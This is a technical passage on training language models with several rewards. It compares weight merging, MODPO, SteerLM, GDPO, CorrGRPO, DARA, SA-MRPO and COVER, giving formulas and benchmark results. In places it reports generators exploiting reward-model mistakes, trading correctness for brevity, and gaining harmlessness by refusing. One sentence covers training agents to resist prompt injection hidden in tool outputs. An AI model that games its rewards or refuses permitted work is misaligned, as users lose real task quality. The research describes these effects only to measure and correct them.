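In tests of merging, LLaMA-7B wrote summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. The tests compared merged generators with generators trained by PPO on weighted sums of the rewards. The score was the distance from an ideal result on both rewards, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while the weighted sums scored 0.340 and 1.186. Merging was therefore about as good, but it took only two training runs, while the weighted sums took one for each weighting.

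Merging can also fail to improve on the original model. Rame and colleagues trained an image model separately to locate small, medium and large objects, but an equal average of the three resulting models performed only as well as the model had before reinforcement learning.

#### Merging repeatedly during training

Specialists trained on conflicting rewards may drift too far apart to merge well. IterativeRS, introduced in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025), therefore merges them every $m$ steps and restarts all of them from the average. If $m$ is the total number of steps, the method is a rewarded soup. If $m = 1$, averaging the separate updates is the same as making one update on the weighted sum of the rewards, at least with plain gradient descent.

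The researchers prove a bound on how far the result can be from the best generator. The bound suggests that a value of $m$ between the extremes may work best and that similar objectives are easier to combine. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single lowest point, which isn't true of language models, so $m$ still has to be chosen by experiment.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts with three rewards, merging every 40 steps out of 160. Their method's average score was 0.485, compared with 0.473 for a rewarded soup and 0.453 for PPO on combined rewards. For faithfulness to the post, it scored 0.693, compared with 0.673 for the soup and 0.653 for PPO. Part of the lead over PPO may come from the evaluation. For both merging methods, the researchers tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the generator that scored highest on the reward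 models, which also supplied most of the final score. The PPO run had no selection step.

IterativeRS also had the highest average reward when generating DNA sequences and small molecules. But its results for molecules were the least even across the three objectives, so the method doesn't always improve balance.

### Using several scores without reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use several scores without reinforcement learning is to combine them into one and then build preference pairs, though the pairs no longer contain the separate scores. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had their generator write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They ranked the responses by a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, then ran DPO with the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

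Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, keep that information by changing the DPO loss. Their method, MODPO, uses preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and reward models for the others. As in ordinary DPO, the best generator for a combined reward satisfies $\sum_i w_i r_i = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for $r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

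$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

where

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The sum over the other objectives acts as a margin. Suppose people find response A more helpful than B with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, but A scores two points lower on safety. With equal weights, the combined gap is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best generator therefore has $\Delta = -5$, which makes A about 150 times less likely relative to B than it was before training. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels would have made A more likely.

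Zhou and colleagues trained generators with six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO did at least as well as PPO on the combined reward, although PPO was slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless. MODPO also beat both a merge of two DPO-trained generators and a single generator trained with DPO on the two datasets mixed together. On QA-Feedback, MODPO did better than PPO on relevance, factuality and completeness, each paired with overall preference, but Zhou and colleagues graded the outputs with the same reward models they used in training. None of these experiments included human evaluation.

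One safety run took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with PPO, and one question-answering run took 9.4 with MODPO and 34.0 with PPO. However, MODPO needs a separate run for every weighting. Six weightings for safety would take about 24 GPU hours, while the two PPO runs for a rewarded soup would take roughly 28 and allow any weighting. MODPO therefore uses less compute when a developer needs only a few fixed weightings.

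### Choosing between the methods

The HelpSteer2 experiments offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter reward model and the same Llama 3 base model for several methods:

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, then DPO on combined scores | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
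| PPO on combined scores | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena Hard both compare responses with those of a reference model. Many of the differences on these two benchmarks are within the margin of error, which is about 1.4 points either way for AlpacaEval and 2 to 3 for Arena Hard. The researchers also used MT Bench to choose which version of each generator to keep, so the MT Bench scores may be slightly inflated.

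The clearest difference is on TruthfulQA, where PPO lowered the score by four points even though correctness had the largest weight in its reward. The researchers suspect that PPO made the generator worse at multiple-choice questions, which were rare in the training prompts but are the format of this version of TruthfulQA. DPO used the same weights without a similar drop, so the weights alone don't explain PPO's drop.

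No method won on every test, so the choice depends more on practical requirements:

| Method | Training | Changing priorities later | What the reward model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | One PPO run per weighting | Retrain | Accurate scores for parts of responses, even as the generator changes |
| SteerLM | One or two supervised runs | Edit the prompt | Scores that mean the same thing for every prompt |
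| DPA | Several rounds of sampling and fine-tuning | Edit the prompt | Accurate rankings of many responses to the same prompt |
| Rewarded soups | One reinforcement learning run per reward | Average the parameters again | Rewards that are safe to maximise one at a time |
| IterativeRS | Like a rewarded soup, with repeated merging | Partly, in the last merge | Reliable scores throughout training |
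| MODPO | One DPO-style run per weighting | Retrain | Comparable scores for every objective except the one with preference pairs |

SteerLM needs scores on a fixed scale, which regression provides and Bradley–Terry training does not. But its basic version uses the reward model to score only existing responses, so training does not steer the generator toward new responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training can still be unstable. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model on dialogue and reached a very high perplexity, although that version used a different training procedure from NVIDIA's.

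Rewarded soups, by contrast, train a separate specialist on each reward, so the rewards don't need to share a scale. But this also means that a specialist isn't penalised for doing badly on the other rewards. In the QA-Feedback experiment, for example, the generator copied long passages once the relevance reward was removed. Averaging the specialists may dilute such behaviour, but the mixing weights then have to compensate for a badly trained specialist as well as balance the rewards.

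In the research from 2025 and 2026, combining scores first is the most common approach. *GDPO*, *IntelliAsk* and Li and colleagues' work on safe generation all train on several scores with reinforcement learning, and *MINT* builds DPO pairs from the lower of two scores. Researchers are still developing merging methods, such as IterativeRS. Conditioning on scores appears mainly as a baseline. Ghari and colleagues compared their method with Rewards-in-Context, which also puts scores in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context did worst on summaries and molecules but beat both combined rewards and rewarded soups on DNA sequences, where the labelled data closely resembled the pre-training data. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) used a SteerLM-style model, fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations with attribute labels, as a baseline for a generator that learns attribute control during pre-training. These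 are research systems, so we can't tell from them which methods the leading laboratories use in their products.

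## Normalising several rewards in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO normalises each response's reward by subtracting the average reward of the responses to the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. With one kind of reward, this puts every prompt on the same scale. With several, the result depends on whether the developer adds the rewards together before or after normalising.

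### Adding first or normalising first

Suppose the generator writes $G$ responses to a prompt, and response $j$ gets a score $r_{jk}$ on each of $K$ rewards. The usual approach adds the rewards and then computes the advantage:

$$A_j^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{jk}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed across the $G$ responses. For example, a group might have two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness and brevity. If one response fails both and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response passes both while the other still fails both, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71.

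GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed in 2026, reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole training batch:

$$A_{jk} = \frac{r_{jk} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_{jk}, \qquad \hat A_j = \frac{S_j - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

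A reward on which all the responses tie contributes zero. The last step keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds more rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. With equal weights, and before that last step, the two methods compare as follows:

| Response 1 | Response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both | Passes one | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
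| Fails both | Passes both | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Passes one | Passes both | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Passes only correctness | Passes only brevity | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row shows that GDPO does not remove every tie. When three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, GDPO's formula gives normalised scores of (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for each response. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that GDPO would separate these responses.

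With more varied groups, GDPO does separate responses that have the same total. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and the last is wrong and too long. The first three all have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. Under GDPO, the correct answer gets 1.5 for correctness and −0.87 for brevity, or 0.63 in all. The short wrong answers each get −0.5 and 0.87, or 0.37 in all. The correct answer ranks higher because fewer answers in this group were correct than were short.

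#### Rewards on different scales

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's weights or final batch step, to stop the reward that varies most from dominating the sum. For a plain sum of two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives correlations with the advantage of 0.20 and 0.98 respectively. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71. In general, separate normalisation gives each of $K$ unrelated rewards a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, at least for large groups.

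Separate normalisation also lets a developer multiply a reward by ten or add a constant to it without changing the advantages. Ichihara and colleagues tried a simpler method in a translation experiment. They measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and used those fixed values throughout. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group, but it requires an extra pass over the data, and the fixed values may not suit a different dataset.

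### GDPO's results

#### Calling tools

In the first of their three experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using about 4,000 examples. One reward checked the format of the response and was 0 or 1. The other compared the tool calls with the right ones and ran from −3 to 3. The test was the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and the results are averages over five runs:

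| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that groups with total rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) got different advantages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. One likely reason is that the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, so groups that varied only in format produced much smaller advantages than groups that varied in correctness.

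#### Solving maths problems within a length limit

For mathematics, the rewards were a correct final answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
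| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. However, all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before.

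The training curves show that accuracy fell because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. Both methods reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

#### Why changing the weights did little

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would give it a larger relative weight. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. The share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, not always in the expected direction, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

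When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, raising the weight on correctness has no effect. Under GRPO, lowering the weight on length has no effect either, because the weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the normalised advantage and cancels. A length weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, so these problems push the model towards shorter answers just as strongly. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they don't cancel within a group, but shortening answers is still the easier way to increase the reward.

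Conditional credit, which here meant rewarding a short response only if it was also correct, had a much larger effect. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the original model's 85.6%. GRPO with the same condition reached only 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Under GDPO, accuracy on the four other benchmarks changed by between −0.4 and 1.9 points, so the benefit was mostly on the hardest problems. With conditional credit, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of long responses.

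#### Writing programs

The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of test cases a program passed. Another was the conditional length reward, which required the program to pass every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Averaged over four benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
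|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was that it passed more tests. With three, it passed about as many tests as GRPO but produced fewer long responses and fewer errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's error rate by about seven points and its test pass rate by about 1.4 points.

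#### Results from other researchers

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used GDPO with continuous rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, and language models scored each caption for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. On DCScore, a test of whether captions are correct and complete, GDPO raised the model's score from 43.3 to 52.0, while GRPO lowered it to 38.0. GRPO also lowered the model's scores on two other caption tests.

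Ye and colleagues think this happens because GRPO loses detail when it adds the rewards. Differences in the rewards' scales are another possible cause. Captions became about a quarter shorter under GRPO, which would happen if the accuracy reward dominated the total, since a short caption has fewer chances to be wrong.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, repeated the tool-calling and maths experiments, with mixed results. On a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark, GDPO again beat GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy was 50.4% against GRPO's 48.5%, and its rate of correct formatting was 97.1% against 81.0%. In mathematics, GRPO was more accurate than GDPO on all three models after 50 steps, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, though GDPO kept more responses within the limit. After 100 steps, GRPO was ahead on both measures with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.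 Liu and colleagues trained for much longer, 500 steps, and saw GRPO become unstable only late in training. GDPO's benefit in mathematics may therefore depend on the length of training.

The results in *What Broke & Why* are more negative, as none of its four GDPO-style runs beat a single reward that credited secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. The first run normalised five rewards separately, and the paper attributes its poor result to the other four diluting the correctness reward. This fits the result in *MO-GRPO*, since each of five unrelated rewards has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. The other runs are weaker evidence, because one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

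### CorrGRPO and the size of the denominator

GDPO changes both the numerator and the denominator of GRPO's formula, while *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the denominator. *CorrGRPO* starts from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. When rewards rise and fall together, the total varies more and GRPO's denominator grows. This reduces the advantage, which is useful when several rewards repeat the same information. But covariance also depends on scale, so one reward with a large scale can determine almost the whole denominator.

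In their example, two small rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and a third reward is only weakly related to them but has a much larger scale. The third reward alone accounts for 91% of the total variance, and the strong link between the other two hardly matters. CorrGRPO therefore replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no scale:

$$A_j^{\text{Corr}} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\rho_{kl}}}$$

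Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group, and a reward that does not vary counts as zero.

In the two-response case, CorrGRPO gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 for totals of (0, 1). It gives the same advantages for totals of (0, 2), because the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the denominator therefore doubles along with the numerator. GDPO counts passing both tests as twice the achievement of passing one, while CorrGRPO counts the second pass as a repetition of the first. GDPO's approach makes sense if the rewards measure different things, but CorrGRPO's makes more sense for scores that measure nearly the same thing, such as HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness.

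As Hu and colleagues point out, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages for one prompt by the same positive number. It therefore can't distinguish responses with equal total rewards, and a reward with a large scale still dominates the ranking within a group. Any improvement over GRPO must come from changing the overall size of the updates and the relative weight of each prompt.

Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing all tests and speed. CorrGRPO solved more problems than GRPO or GDPO at every model size, averaged over four benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. Replacing only GDPO's final denominator with one based on correlations lowered its average to 48.2%, so combining the two methods did worse than using either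 alone.

They also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks not used in training, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.2% of the time with CorrGRPO, compared with 13.5% with GRPO. They did not compare CorrGRPO with GDPO on this task.

### DARA and rewards that rarely vary

GDPO gives rewards similar influence within a group, but not over a whole batch. If every response to a prompt passes a test, or every response fails it, the test contributes nothing for that prompt. Zheng and colleagues call a group active for a reward if its responses differ on that reward. They measure a reward's influence by adding up its squared advantages, and show that under GDPO the sum for reward $k$ is

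$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch and $\pi_k$ is the share of groups that are active for reward $k$.

The share of active groups can be very small for a reward the generator nearly always earns. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, the share is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With $G = 4$ responses per prompt, about 88% of groups are active at a pass rate of 50%, but only 4% are at 99%. Sampling 16 responses raises the share at 99% to 15%.

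Their method, DARA (Density-Aware Reward Aggregation), multiplies each reward's normalised advantages by

$$w_k = \min\left(w_{\max},\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\max}}{\pi_k}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the share for the most active reward and $w_{\max}$ is a cap, set to 5 in the maths experiments. If correctness varies in 80% of groups and length in 20%, length gets a weight of 2. Squaring that weight makes up for the fourfold difference in activity. The researchers' preferred variant gives the extra weight only to positive advantages. Otherwise, a correct answer that was slightly too long would receive a larger penalty as well.

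DARA mainly made training faster. In the tool-calling experiment, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. In the maths experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, DARA took 50 to 56 steps to get 99% of responses to meet the length limit, while GDPO took 142. DARA's final tool-calling scores were similar to GDPO's.

In mathematics, faster progress on the length objective did not reliably improve accuracy. After 50 steps, the preferred variant was 0.9 points more accurate than GDPO on DeepSeek-R1-7B but 0.5 points less accurate on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The version that also amplified negative advantages kept almost every response short but was less accurate than GDPO on both models. A fixed weight of 5 on length produced even shorter responses than the preferred variant but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter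 model.

### Objectives that the generator has already mastered

DARA gives the most help to rewards that rarely vary, and a reward may rarely vary because the generator has almost mastered it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue for the opposite correction. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward as GDPO does but lowers the weight of any reward whose average is near its maximum:

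$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch, and the saturation $s_k$ is how far that average has moved from the lowest possible value towards the highest. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO.

Suppose the average reward is 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal starting weights, format is multiplied by 0.05 and correctness by 0.6. A response with a normalised score of 1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness has an advantage of 1 under GDPO, so training makes it more likely. After reweighting, its advantage is $0.075 - 0.3 = -0.225$, so training makes it less likely. In this example, the advantage becomes negative once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.44.

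Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO in three maths configurations, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%, but each configuration had only one training run and AIME has few problems. Slightly more responses broke the length limit in most comparisons, though never more than 1.7%. In coding, SA-MRPO passed a larger share of tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks and a smaller share on the other, and its error rates were higher on three.

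A further experiment used several training runs for each method. It started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that averaged 47.8% on four maths benchmarks with responses of about 2,200 tokens:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was clearly more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were also much longer, so the two methods balanced accuracy and length differently. SAW, which weights rewards by how much they vary relative to their average, is a closer comparison because its responses were as long as SA-MRPO's. SA-MRPO's 2.5-point lead over SAW is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 2 points for each method.

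The formula also assumes that the generator can still improve when a reward's average is low. If correctness stays at 0.4 because the remaining problems are too hard for the generator, or because the verifier rejects valid answers, the correctness reward still keeps most of its weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that the method does not guarantee that the generator will retain a skill it has mastered, although the skill's weight rises again if its average falls.

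### What normalisation leaves undecided

These corrections can change the same reward's weight in opposite directions. If 98% of responses are safe, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ would cut the weight on safety to about 5% of its original value, because the average safety reward is close to its maximum. DARA would probably raise the weight, because only the few groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses still provide a training signal for safety. Reducing the weight is reasonable for an objective like format, where an occasional failure does little harm, but the 2% of responses that are still unsafe may be the main reason to continue training.

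GDPO favours whichever success is rarer in the group. In the earlier example, this helped the correct answer. But suppose two of four answers are correct but too long, one is wrong but short, and the last fails both tests. The short wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.63, while the correct ones each get 0.37. GRPO would give all three the same advantage. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a wrong answer is useless however short it is.

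Ichihara and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. Equal influence is reasonable when objectives matter equally, but not when one is safety and another is style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as an implicit form of reward weighting and argues that conflicting objectives can still interfere with each other's updates.

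A developer who normalises the rewards therefore still has to choose weights. Normalising makes those weights easier to interpret, because the effect of a weight of 2 no longer depends on whether a score runs from 0 to 1 or from −3 to 3.

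## How training on a combined reward can harm an objective

Even after weights are chosen and scores normalised, training can make an objective worse, because it raises the combined reward and gains on two easy objectives can outweigh a loss on a hard one. Two accounts explain when this happens. The first, cross-objective interference, is based on how an objective varies with the combined reward among the generator's current responses. The second, multi-reward hacking, is based on which behaviour earns reward most reliably.

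### Cross-objective interference

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) use "cross-objective interference" to mean training that improves some objectives while others get worse. They derive a simple rule for predicting how a single update affects each objective.

#### The covariance law

Take one prompt, and let the generator write response $y$ with probability $p(y)$. Each response has a combined score $s(y)$ and a reward $r_m(y)$ for objective $m$. An update that raises the average score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current generator, gives new probabilities proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is about $1 + \eta s$. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

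$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s])\big]$$

Responses that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in objective $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

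The error is of order $\eta^2$. An objective therefore improves, to first order, if responses with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective. With several prompts, the covariance is averaged over them. For a weighted sum, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m\,\mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j\neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first part is never negative when the weight is positive, so an objective's own reward always helps improve it, but only to the extent that the sampled responses differ on that objective. On very hard problems, the responses barely differ in correctness.

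Suppose a generator has only two responses to a prompt. One is accurate but long and badly laid out, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity and clarity. The other is wrong but short and clear, so it scores 0, 1 and 1. Their totals are 1 and 2. If the generator writes the wrong response 20% of the time, the covariance between accuracy and the total is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1-0) \times (1-2) = -0.16$. At a step size of 0.1, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.016 in one update. The exact fall is 0.0165. Repeating the update gives:

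| Updates | Share of accurate responses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 35% | 1.65 |
| 30 | 17% | 1.83 |

In this example, accuracy would need a weight above 2 to reverse the decline.

The covariance can also change sign during training. With a third response that scores 0 on everything, the covariance between accuracy and the total becomes the share of accurate responses multiplied by one minus the average total. Early on, when most responses score 0 and the average total is below 1, accuracy rises. Once the average passes 1, accuracy falls, even though the rewards and weights haven't changed.

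#### Testing nine ways to combine rewards

Lu and Jiang tested nine methods. Five combine the rewards, including a weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers and a smooth variant of the minimum rule. The other four compute a gradient for each objective and combine the gradients. The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a boxed answer and some sign of step-by-step structure, such as two bullet points or the words "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

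They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random fluctuation, while another objective improved. They tested ten methods, including their own, on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. Interference occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, but in only one of the ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the one that used the weighted sum. Accuracy suffered every time. GRPO produced a similar split between the models.

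Accuracy can also decline when it is the only reward, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective separately:

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

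Most of the loss therefore comes from training on the objectives together. Conciseness is the most likely cause, since the accuracy reward alone produced clear answers of about 500 tokens. This conciseness reward also pushes unusually hard for short responses, because its target drops as responses get shorter and the generator can keep getting rewarded for cutting more. A fixed length limit stops rewarding cuts once a response fits.

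The difference between the models persists at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Responses from Qwen3-8B also became shorter, but settled at about 650 tokens, compared with about 100 for the other models.

Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near a poor solution when the generator gives little probability to the best response, or when the updates for different tokens cancel out. This might explain why the model matters, but calculating the relevant quantities for real language models takes too much computation. Their condition also concerns only the combined reward, which can reach its maximum while one objective falls.

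#### What the covariances do not explain

The law held in one test but not in another. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as a required format, "helpfulness" covaried negatively with the total reward on 42% of training prompts. Only helpfulness and conciseness declined, and conciseness had started at its maximum. But helpfulness was just a word count, capped at 150, so it conflicted with conciseness by definition.

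On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of training prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy under the weighted sum fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only one small step. This is not a full explanation, because a series of small steps with positive covariances should add up to an improvement. The derivation also assumes that the probabilities for each prompt change independently, while a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. In addition, the covariances were measured on training prompts and the accuracy on a test set. The 60/20/20 split left only about 300 problems for training and 100 for testing, so the generator could have kept improving on the training problems while getting worse on new ones.

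#### COVER

COVER (COVariance-floor Enforced Reweighting) raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low. It measures the covariance between each reward and the weight that each response has in the update, and keeps a running average $\bar c_m$. If this average is below a target $c_m^*$, the objective's weight increases:

$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda\,\max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m), \qquad w_m = e^{u_m}$$

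The step size $\eta_\lambda$ controls how fast the weight grows. An objective's weight never decreases, though its share of the total can. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
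| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The best result, 0.435 against 0.358, came with a target so high that the covariance never reached it. COVER therefore raised the weight on accuracy at every step, which made it more like a schedule of growing weights than a controller that responds to the covariance. With a target of 0.15, within the covariance's usual range, COVER did not help. A comparison with a fixed 74% weight on accuracy would show whether the gradual increase matters. Lu and Jiang made a similar comparison only on IFEval, where training with COVER led to better instruction following than training with its average weights held fixed (0.714 against 0.676), but lower helpfulness scores.

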